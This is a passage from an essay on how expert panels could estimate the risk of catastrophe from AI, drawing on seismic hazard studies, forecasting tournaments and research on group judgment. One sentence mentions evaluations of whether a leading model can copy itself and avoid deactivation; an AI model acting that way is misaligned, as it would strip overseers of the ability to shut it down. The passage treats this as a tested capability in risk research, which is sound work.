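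Popularity doesn't make an indefensible interpretation defensible, either. In a poll, the right weight for Expert 5's model depends on how many informed colleagues would accept it. Its defensibility depends on whether anyone can justify applying a Californian relationship to eastern earthquakes, and whether the resulting predictions match eastern records. If neither is true, his model falls outside the range and should get no weight.

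Complete removal may seem harsh when the organiser could keep the model at a token 1%. But a token weight can have a large effect when the rejected figure is extreme. If the defensible models put a risk at 0.1% and an indefensible one puts it at 50%, a weight of 1% on the second gives

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%.

The result is six times what the defensible models imply, and almost all of the increase comes from a model that nobody could defend. The same rule protects an inconvenient minority view, because if its proponents can defend the 50% figure when challenged, the evaluators have to include it and explain the weight they chose.

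### How a current study works

The 2018 guidelines focus mainly on Level 3 studies, in which one team evaluates the evidence and builds the final model. The team holds three workshops. The first covers the most important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents of alternative models and methods make their cases and answer objections. The team then works out its weights in smaller meetings. At the third workshop, its members see feedback on their preliminary model, such as how much each group of earthquake sources contributes to the hazard at the site.

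This feedback shows which disputes are worth more time. If two models give nearly the same hazard estimate, the team can stop arguing about them. On PEGASOS, a Swiss project, experts received charts showing how much each disputed issue added to total uncertainty.

A separate panel of peer reviewers follows the project from the beginning. They check that the team has looked at all the relevant evidence and justified its choices, and they can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. Budnitz and colleagues recommended this kind of review but admitted that reviewers who help shape a study lose some independence from it.

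The reviewers have to rely on judgment because no calculation can show that a study has captured the full range. That would require checking the study against a complete list of defensible interpretations, which is what the study is meant to produce. Earthquake records help little, because a decade without severe shaking is almost as compatible with an annual chance of one in 1,000 as with one in 10,000. The 1997 committee proposed that separate groups using its method should get comparable results, meaning that their broad uncertainty bands overlap. That is worth checking, but two groups that read the same papers could overlook the same possibility.

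### Finding impartial evaluators for AI

The 2018 guidelines allow for natural hazards besides earthquakes, and organisers have used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. Applying it to AI would be a bigger departure, and one difficulty would be choosing impartial evaluators. Many people who know the subject well have published an estimate of the risk or work for an organisation with a known position. Superforecasters have less of a professional stake, but nine of the 11 skeptics on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 panel were superforecasters. People with middling estimates aren't automatically impartial either, since they may be proponents of a middling view.

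Budnitz and colleagues offer a partial solution by treating impartiality as a task people perform. The same person can argue for a model in one workshop and evaluate all the models in the next, and the facilitator has to step in if someone can't switch roles. The 2023 panel gives some reason for hope, because its members could list the other camp's best arguments, which is the first thing an evaluator needs to do.

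An evaluator must also decide how much weight those arguments deserve, and the panel's final medians, 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned members, suggest that this would be harder. Suppose a skeptic treats 20% as one interpretation that might be right. Giving it a weight of just 1% would contribute

1% × 20% = 0.2%,

which is already more than the skeptic's whole estimate. Someone at 0.12% can give it a weight of 0.6% at most. A facilitator could put this to each skeptic and ask whether they consider the concerned camp's case indefensible, or whether they had been reporting what their own model implies without allowing for the chance that it is wrong. The first answer calls for a technical reason, and the second calls for a new estimate.

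Concerned members should answer the same kind of question, although the arithmetic constrains their estimates less. Someone whose own model implies a 25% risk could give 20% weight to an interpretation with almost no risk and still report a risk of about 20%. The facilitator would have to ask directly how much weight they had given to the skeptics' case, because the estimate doesn't reveal it.

If the experts did act as evaluators, their estimates might move closer together without anyone changing sides. Suppose that, of the two pictures of AI in Field's survey, the controllable tool implies a risk of 0.5% and the uncontrollable agent a risk of 20%. An optimist who gives them weights of 90% and 10% would estimate the risk at about 2.5%, and a pessimist who gives them 40% and 60% would estimate it at 12.2%. The experts' estimates would then differ by a factor of about five, compared with 40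 for the two pictures. The seismic workshops found a similar effect, and an organiser could easily check whether it holds for AI by asking members of an existing panel for weights as well as probabilities.

### What "defensible" could mean for AI

Seismologists could test Expert 5's model against recordings of eastern earthquakes. An AI panel has no data from past AI catastrophes, so it can't reject a high or low estimate this way and has only weaker tests.

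One test of whether estimates are defensible is consistency. A set of estimates fails if it makes a narrow outcome more probable than a broader one that includes it. Another test is whether the person giving an extreme figure can show how they reached it. The lowest starting estimate on the 2023 panel was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. That leaves almost no room for an error in the argument behind it, so a proponent would need to explain why such an error is so unlikely. Someone nearly certain of catastrophe would have to explain the same thing about each step that leads there.

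Evidence about existing AI systems can settle some of the smaller questions. For example, testers can find out whether a leading model can copy itself and avoid deactivation outside a laboratory. Evaluators could then reject an interpretation that depends on a false claim about this, though they still wouldn't know the probability of extinction.

Expert 5 was criticized for applying a relationship from one region to another without showing that it still held, and both camps on AI do something similar. Skeptics reason from how slowly the world usually changes, and concerned members reason from extinct species. To pass the same test, each side would have to say which features of the earlier cases produced the outcome and whether AI shares them. Neither side could do this easily. The evaluators could not fairly apply the test to only one camp, and if they threw out every argument that relies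 on such an analogy, they might have very little left.

Tests like these would exclude careless arguments and some extreme figures, but they would probably not rule out interpretations near 1% or near 20%. Evaluators would then disagree about how much weight to give each interpretation, and their choice of weights would change the combined estimate, just as the split of seats can. But evaluators must justify the weights by the strength of each case, whereas a proportional panel would take them from a headcount and a balanced panel from a rule of equal treatment.

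Dividing the question into parts would help, as earthquake specialists do when they analyze the source of an earthquake separately from the shaking it causes at a site. The 2023 panel disagreed about timing, AI's goals and society's response, which require different specialists. An economist who studies regulation can be a resource expert on society's response without having an opinion on how AI systems acquire goals. Evaluators might also find a view defensible on one part and weak on another, and a single figure for the whole risk would not show this difference.

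### Who decides

In a SSHAC study, the integrators decide the result and must be willing to defend it as their own. This makes a few people clearly responsible, but it also gives them a great deal of influence. An organiser who can't bias the result through the allocation of seats could still do so by choosing sympathetic integrators, which outsiders would find harder to detect than a lopsided list of members.

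Nuclear studies have an outside check because a regulator must accept the plant owner's hazard estimate. The AI panels run so far have reported mainly to their funders and readers. Peer reviewers could provide part of that check if the organiser weren't the only one choosing them. Each camp might nominate two reviewers, who would see the evaluators' reasons for rejecting any interpretation and could publish an objection. They wouldn't need a veto, which would let either camp keep its weakest arguments in the study or block the study.

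Budnitz and colleagues doubted that one facilitator could have all the necessary skills, and proposed a team of two or three people who together understand the technical subject, how the inputs affect the final result, and how to elicit judgments. In a study of AI risk, the technical member would probably have a known opinion on the risk. Two technical members with opposing views would be safer than one, so equal numbers may be worth having on the team that runs the study, even if nobody counts optimists and pessimists among the proponents.

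Money and time are further obstacles. The 1997 committee had in mind sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more, and hoped for results that stayed stable for five to ten years. An estimate of AI risk is unlikely to last that long, given how far researchers' answers moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and how much the technology has changed since. The 2018 guidelines include a chapter on when to refine, revise or replace an old study, and an AI panel would need to apply such rules much more often.

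A smaller study would be easier to repeat. At Level 2, one integrator or a small team reads the literature, questions the leading proponents and writes up the result. Budnitz and colleagues estimate that peer review takes 10% to 20% of the total effort in the simplest studies. An AI organiser could start with a Level 2 study and publish every interpretation considered, the reasons for rejecting any of them, and the weight given to the rest. Critics could then substitute their own weights and see how much the answer changes. A full panel may not be worth the expense if the answer hardly changes. If it changes a lot, the organiser can see which arguments the panel should spend its time on.

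## Whether the larger camp is more likely to be right

An organiser who weights camps by size to estimate the risk is treating a headcount as evidence. That makes sense only if experts are more likely to hold a view when it is true, and if each extra expert adds something the others haven't.

### When many judges beat few

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. If each judge has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the judges' mistakes are unrelated, the majority on a panel of 11 is right about 75% of the time. On a panel of 101, that rises to about 98%.

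Combining numerical forecasts can also improve accuracy. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* This is a good reason to ask many people, but it doesn't show that the larger of two camps is right, because the median drew on all the participants.

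Even when a majority is likely to be right, its share of the field isn't the probability that it is right. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, made this point about climate research, where he and Morgan had elicited experts' judgments. Condorcet's judges show why. If a question starts at even odds, each judge who answers yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each who answers no divides them by 1.5. If 100 judges split 80 to 20, the odds are

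1.5⁸⁰⁻²⁰ ≈ 37 billion to 1.

If the 80 had all copied one judge and the 20 had all copied another, each camp would represent only one judge's opinion, and the odds would still be even. An 80% probability would be wrong in both cases.

The argument also works only if the judges have some skill. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) discusses topics on which nobody has the knowledge to make informed predictions. A judge with no predictive skill is right half the time, so each vote multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and a majority of any size is no evidence that its view is correct.

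If a camp's size is such weak evidence that it is right, an organiser who wants an estimate gains little by copying the field's proportions and has more reason to cover every major perspective, as Morgan does. He often brings a junior colleague to the interviews who has recently reviewed the research and has no reputation to protect. If an expert's answer conflicts with a published result, the colleague mentions the result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten it, but more often they know it and explain why they distrust it. On an AI panel, such questions could show which members had examined an argument rather than just heard it.

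### Nine experts and one source

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard the guru gains no further evidence from the followers, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds. If expert X believes a claim H, the odds of H are multiplied by

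P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

If expert Y also believes it, the odds are multiplied again by

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

Suppose Y would agree with X equally often whether X was right or wrong. The second ratio is then one, and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. This is true of a blind follower, who always agrees with X, but also of someone who agrees 40% of the time when X is right and 40% of the time when X is wrong.

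Suppose nine experts believe a proposed method of controlling AI systems will fail, but only one of them has tested it. A reader starts at even odds. The expert who tested the method had a 60% chance of reaching this belief if it will fail and a 20% chance if it will work, so the odds of failure rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the other eight had reached the same belief through separate tests of the same quality, the odds would be 3⁹ to 1, or 19,683 to 1.

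But the other eight only read the first expert's paper. Each had a 90% chance of agreeing with it if it was right and an 88% chance if it was wrong, because a careful reader occasionally catches a mistake. The odds become

3 × (0.90 ÷ 0.88)⁸ ≈ 3.6 to 1,

or 78%. The first expert moved the reader from 50% to 75%, and the other eight together added only three points. Now suppose two more experts test the method separately and don't conclude that it will fail. By the same 60% and 20% figures, each of them halves the odds, leaving the probability of failure at about 47%. Two independent dissenters have more than cancelled out nine believers.

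Goldman says Y can add evidence either by studying the question separately or by listening to X's reasons and checking them against objections that X never considered. He accepts that numbers may be a fair guide when nearly all the experts agree and are somewhat independent of each other. When the split is more even, he thinks a layperson has to ask how reliable and independent the members of each side are. The surveys that put pessimists at 17% to 58% of respondents fall under this harder case.

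Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that we should assume experts are independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. Members of the 2023 panel on AI risk gave largely matching lists of each side's best arguments. They may have drawn on a few shared sources or found the same good arguments separately.

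Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. One reason to doubt that it does is that if students tend to follow the teacher whose claims survive questioning, a large following is some evidence that the teacher is right. Goldman's formula can allow for this, because such students are more likely to agree with a teacher who is right than with one who is wrong. A panel organiser still has to find out whether the followers chose their teacher this way.

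Experts can share an error even when they can measure the answer. Morgan reproduces Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff's chart of historical estimates of the speed of light. For over two decades, the uncertainty ranges around the officially recommended values did not include the best value known today. Physicists could eventually correct this with better measurements, but an AI panel can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

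Most experts are neither copies of each other nor fully independent. Suppose that, within each camp, any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n experts is then as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + 0.25 × (n − 1))

independent experts. By this formula, 80 optimists count as 3.9 independent experts and 20 pessimists count as 3.5. The larger camp has four times as many people but only about 11% more evidence. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI risk, but even a modest one makes proportional weights hard to justify as a measure of evidence.

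### How people end up in each camp

Career choices can also distort a headcount. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, so experts probably expect human-level AI too soon. That argument is about timing, but a similar one applies to risk, because fear of AI gives people a reason to go into safety research and a reason to avoid building AI.

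Suppose 1,000 students read the same arguments and 300 become worried. The students then choose careers as follows, with the rest going into other fields.

| | Safety research | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Worried students | 60 | 15 |
| Unworried students | 7 | 140 |
| Share worried | 90% | 10% |

Nine in ten safety researchers are worried and nine in ten developers aren't, even before anyone has learned anything on the job. When pessimists cite the near-unanimity of safety researchers, or optimists cite the calm of developers, their evidence mostly reflects how those people chose their careers.

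Combining the two professions doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how many jobs each one offers. In the example, 34% of the combined group are worried. If AI companies had hired twice as many students of each kind, the figure would be 24%. More money for safety research would raise it. Grace and colleagues looked beyond these two professions by surveying people who had published at leading AI venues, but their respondents had still chosen to work on AI.

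People may have chosen their careers for good reasons, so selection doesn't show that either camp is wrong. Careers also don't separate the camps completely, since some worried people join AI companies to make the products safer. An organiser could ask candidates what they believed before they entered the field and what changed their minds. A safety researcher who set out to show that the fears were mistaken but came to share them tells us more than one who was frightened from the start. The same is true of a developer who started out worried and lost the fear after examining the arguments.

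Taking a job can also change a person's judgment. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports funded by nonprofits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may also have funded research on more promising drugs, so the gap may not all be due to bias. Developers may have a financial interest in low estimates of AI risk, while safety researchers may depend on funders who take the danger seriously. These interests are a reason to check both groups' arguments, but the organiser can't tell from them which group is closer to the truth.

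### Weights from track records

A panel's organiser could score experts instead of counting them. Cooke's method does this with seed questions, whose answers the organiser can check. For each question, an expert gives three values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about nine in ten true answers will fall between the lowest and highest values.

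The method gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the correct answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, because a range can contain the true value and still be too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and some experts get no weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 panels with 516 experts, only 133 of whom passed a standard test of statistical accuracy. The researchers calculated performance weights from about 80% of each panel's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with the questions divided differently. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies on a score that combined statistical accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. Their statistical accuracy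 was slightly lower, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but their narrower ranges made up for this.

The researchers also tested whether the high scorers had been lucky. They shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times and recorded the average statistical accuracy each time. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real average should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts really were better than others, and the subjects included political violence and geopolitics as well as volcanoes and ice sheets.

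Cooke invented the method, but the tests are a serious argument for it, with two limits that matter for AI. The researchers tested the weights mainly on other seed questions, because the outcomes a panel cares about often can't be observed soon. The weights for a single panel can also be unstable. On a 2018 panel about ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one test. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which 13 questions the researchers used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the method but not any particular panel's weights.

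### Scores from the 2022 tournament

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. Three were about AI systems' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group gave to what happened.

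| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. The AI experts in the tournament had also been much more worried about extinction, so a pessimist could cite these results as support. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the four results as independent, when rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

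The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are scored together. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. On climate technology, the domain experts were too hopeful. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

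In earlier contests on AI progress run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters underestimated progress and experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A rule that gave experts more weight because of the 2022 tournament would have done badly in those contests.

The tournament's organisers also compared each participant's accuracy with their long-term estimates and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Accurate forecasters weren't consistently more worried or less worried than inaccurate ones, so weighting forecasters by their accuracy on these questions would give neither camp a clear advantage.

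### What newer forecasts add

A survey of forecasts for 2025 gives a more direct test. Its 421 participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%. Their median forecasts were close on two difficult tests of AI research and mathematics, too high on one coding test, and too low on tests of cybersecurity and computer use. They forecast combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

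Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also separates participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 from those who expected it later. On the questions about AI's abilities, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant. These groups differ on timing rather than risk, but timing is one of the main things that optimists and pessimists disagree about.

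The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a difficult coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, though the test had only 15 problems, so that score meant five correct answers.

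By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on every measure. The median superforecaster gave 2028 as the year when an AI system would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert gave 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that, over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts had. An organiser who treated superforecasters as the slow-progress camp in 2026, based on their 2022 forecasts, would have been out of date.

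### From test scores to 2100

Pessimists can fairly say that rapid progress supports part of their case, since both camps think it raises the danger. But many optimists already expect powerful AI. On the 2023 panel, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. Suppose that someone with both estimates thinks the catastrophe could happen only if AI gets that far. If they became certain that it would, and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk would rise only to

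0.12% ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.13%.

Benchmark forecasts test only one of the camps' main disagreements, the one about timing, and only over a few years. Forecasters can also do well on short-range questions through habits that are useless for judging AI's goals or society's response. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. A forecaster can score well by extending a trend without having any view on whether people can control advanced AI.

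We would learn very slowly which camp is right by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose one camp puts the risk of catastrophe between 2026 and 2100 at 1%, the other puts it at 20%, and both spread it evenly over the period. The optimists would then see a 99.9% chance of getting through the first ten years safely, and the pessimists a 97.0% chance. Ten safe years would therefore favour the optimists by only 1.03 to 1. If the pessimists expect most of the danger to come later, we would learn even less from the same ten years.

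The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare forecasters' accuracy with their long-term views again when more tournament questions resolve in 2030. Until then, an organiser can use existing accuracy scores for the parts of the problem they cover. For example, members who have forecast AI progress well could get more weight on when particular abilities will arrive, but not on whether those abilities will lead to disaster.

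## How the mix of a panel changes its members' judgments

If panel members talk before they submit their estimates, the mix of people on the panel may affect those estimates. Two panels drawn from the same field could then give different answers even if the organiser weighted the estimates in the same way.

The earlier example of a field that splits 80 to 20 shows how a panel's mix can change its members' judgments. Suppose each member sees the panel's median estimate and then moves 30% of the way towards it. With eight optimists and two pessimists, the median is 1%, so only the pessimists move. With five of each, the median is 10.5%, so both groups move.

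| | Optimists | Pessimists | Result if optimists get 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| After, on the 8-to-2 panel | 1% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| After, on the 5-to-5 panel | 3.85% | 17.15% | 6.5% |

The weights are the same in every row, so they can't remove the difference. If members move only 5% of the way, the two panels end at 4.6% and 5.1%, and the choice of seats hardly matters. How much it matters in practice depends largely on how far real experts move.

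### Doctors who rate their own procedures

Medical researchers have compared panels directly. In a method used at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, doctors rate from 1 to 9 how appropriate a treatment is for many kinds of patient, first alone and then with the rest of the panel. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, the treatment counts as appropriate for a given kind of patient if the median rating is at least 7 and the members don't disagree too widely.

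Coulter, Adams and Shekelle (1995), in *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels*, compared two nine-member panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One combined medical doctors with chiropractors, who practise manipulation, and the other had only chiropractors. Both panels rated more uses inappropriate than appropriate, but chiropractors were more likely to approve a use on the all-chiropractor panel.

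*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared members within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it more favourably than those who don't, and people whose own work has to meet a performance standard are more critical of it. The review found little general evidence that characteristics of members or groups other than specialty affect the result.

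Neither finding shows that members changed each other's minds. An all-chiropractor panel would give higher ratings even if nobody spoke, because its members arrive with more favourable views. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) came closer to separating the effect of members' initial views from their influence on each other. In it, 346 English clinicians in 20 groups rated four treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and back pain. Half the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and the other half mixed GPs with mental health professionals in roughly equal numbers. Everyone rated the treatments privately, saw the whole group's ratings, and then rated privately again. Sixteen groups met for a discussion between the two ratings, and four did everything by post.

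In the first round, mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher than GPs did. In the second round, members moved towards their group's median. For each point that a member's first rating had been above the median, their second rating fell by about 0.3 points. The 30% in the example comes from this figure. Some of that movement is probably due to chance, since an unusually high first answer tends to precede a more ordinary second one.

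After allowing for this pull towards the median, the researchers found that the mix of professions changed the average shift by less than 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. A mixed group could still affect its members by having a different median, as in the example, but mixing had no detectable effect beyond that.

Hutchings and Raine prefer panels with several specialties because such panels can consider a wider range of opinions. That is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer. Among the 16 groups that met, the GP-only panels agreed with the research evidence more often than the mixed ones did.

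### When everyone in the room agrees

Ordinary citizens can move much further than these clinicians did, especially in like-minded company. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and climate change in small groups. The people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, moved further left on every issue, and those from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, moved further right. Psychologists call this group polarisation. People in a like-minded group mainly hear new arguments for the side they already favour, and may also want to please the others.

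In a second paper, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same three researchers report that discussion also made the members of each group more alike. The experiment compared people's opinions before and after they talked, but it had no politically mixed groups, so it can't show how many opponents a group would need to stop the drift.

If a lottery happens to select no pessimists for an AI risk panel, the members might finish even less worried about AI than when they arrived. Members of an all-pessimist panel could become even more worried.

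Like-minded groups don't always become less accurate. Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola put people in groups of only Republicans or only Democrats and asked them politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants saw the other members' answers and could revise their own. Individual answers became 35% more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although the parties had no contact with each other.

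Several differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. The Colorado groups discussed what the country should do, while Becker's groups exchanged answers to factual questions. Becker stresses that his participants wanted to be accurate, and that a group that wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently. Exchanging numbers can improve accuracy if people who are badly wrong revise more than people who are nearly right.

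An AI panel falls between these cases. The probability of catastrophe is a factual question, and members answer it with numbers, but nobody will learn the answer soon or be rewarded for getting close to it. Members who don't change their estimates may be the best informed or just the most stubborn.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether exchanging estimates helped depended on how the starting estimates were distributed, together with how far a few people dominated the exchange. Starting estimates on the 2023 panel of AI skeptics and concerned members ran from one in a billion to 65%, so results from questions about unemployment may be a poor guide to such panels.

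### What opponents add

A related experiment by Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, did include mixed groups. Participants saw a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and forecast the level in 2025. The correct trend was downward, but a small rise at the end of the graph misled many people. About 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals got the direction right at first. Some participants then answered twice more on their own, while others did so in online networks of 20 conservatives and 20 liberals, where each person saw the average answer of four neighbours before revising.

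Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* that 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals in the anonymous mixed networks ended with the right direction. The researchers also ran five networks of conservatives alone and five of liberals alone. Only 71% of conservatives in the conservative-only networks ended with the right direction, 17 points below the mixed networks. Conservatives had started further from the truth, and they gained from meeting opponents. Liberals did equally well in either kind of network.

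That supports mixing people, but an organiser needs to know how much mixing is enough. All the mixed networks were split equally, so we don't know whether 32 conservatives would have learned as much from eight liberals. It also helped that the better-informed side was right. A few opponents might be valuable when the larger camp makes a mistake that the smaller one doesn't, but equal seats won't reveal a mistake that both camps share.

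Opinions have also changed greatly after mixed groups met in person. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, studied more than 500 American voters who met to discuss national issues. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Many of these Republicans had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, and the discussions supplied evidence against both beliefs. The information may therefore have changed their opinions as much as the mix of people did. A panel of AI experts probably has fewer such factual errors to correct.

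Evidence from longer collaborations is weaker, because people choose whom to work with. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) examined the editors of more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on which political articles the editor had worked on. They measured how polarised an article's editors were by the variance (spread) of these scores. If every editor scores either −1 or +1, the variance is 1 when they split equally and 0.64 when they split 80 to 20.

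More polarised teams had better articles, as judged by a machine-learning model. Each one-unit rise in variance multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other subjects. But one unit is the whole distance from a team with identical views to a team split equally between the extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of that size would multiply the odds by

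19^0.04 ≈ 1.12,

an increase of 12%.

This is a correlation. Shi and colleagues allowed for an article's length, its number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience, but a good article may still attract readers from both sides who then start editing it. Their measure of editors' politics was also rough, with a correlation of only 0.35 to stated party preference among the 28 editors in the relevant part of their survey.

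The editors' behaviour on the discussion pages is more useful to a panel organiser. Polarised teams argued at greater length but with fewer hostile outbursts. They covered a narrower range of topics with a more varied vocabulary. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement for a neutral point of view. A panel of AI experts has no such rules unless the organiser writes them.

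### One dissenter, real or assigned

A proportional panel may have only one member from the smaller camp. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They agreed with the actors 32% of the time, and three-quarters did so at least once, according to FORRT's *Conformity*. When one actor gave the right answer, conformity fell to 5%.

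Asch's results suggest that adding a second pessimist to a panel may do more than adding a fifth to keep the first from giving way. This is a reason to avoid a panel of eleven optimists and one pessimist, but only a weak reason to insist on six of each. An expert on AI also can't check the risk the way Asch's participants could check which line was longer. People conformed more when they were unsure of their own judgment, so a lone pessimist could face more pressure than Asch's participants did. On the other hand, the pessimist may have defended the same view in public for years, which could make giving way less likely.

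A dissenter can also help the majority. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger frees the others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. Nemeth also tested whether role-played dissent works as well as real dissent, which matters to an organiser who can't find a pessimist and is considering asking an optimist to play one.

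Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared their preference for a low award. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that B was giving a real opinion, and others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Nemeth had written the arguments in advance, so they were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

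People who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held, while those who heard genuine dissent considered more than one side. In a later experiment, groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, since they have no view of their own to defend or change.

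These experiments measured the quality of people's thinking and solutions, and nobody has shown that a genuine dissenter makes long-range forecasts more accurate. But they are evidence against giving a pessimist's seat to a well-briefed optimist. If the smaller camp has few qualified people, one real member joining by video is probably more useful than two stand-ins.

### How many seats a minority needs

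The best-known thresholds come from the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied women in a large American company in the 1970s. When women made up less than about 15% of a group, Kanter saw them as tokens. They attracted extra attention and felt more pressure to perform, and their colleagues exaggerated how different they were. Their position improved as they approached a third of the group and became equal at around half. Psych Safety's *Men and Women of the Corporation* explains that Kanter attributed these effects to the women's rarity rather than to anything about women, so the theory could apply to any small minority.

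On a panel of twelve, 15% is just under two seats and a third is four. These thresholds may not be reliable, because Kanter drew them from a case study of one firm and later tests have given mixed results. Stichman, Hassell and Archbold (2010), in *Strength in Numbers?*, surveyed 87 officers in an American police department where women were just over 17% of the force. The theory predicts fewer problems above 15%, and men and women gave similar answers on two of the three kinds of problem but differed on the third.

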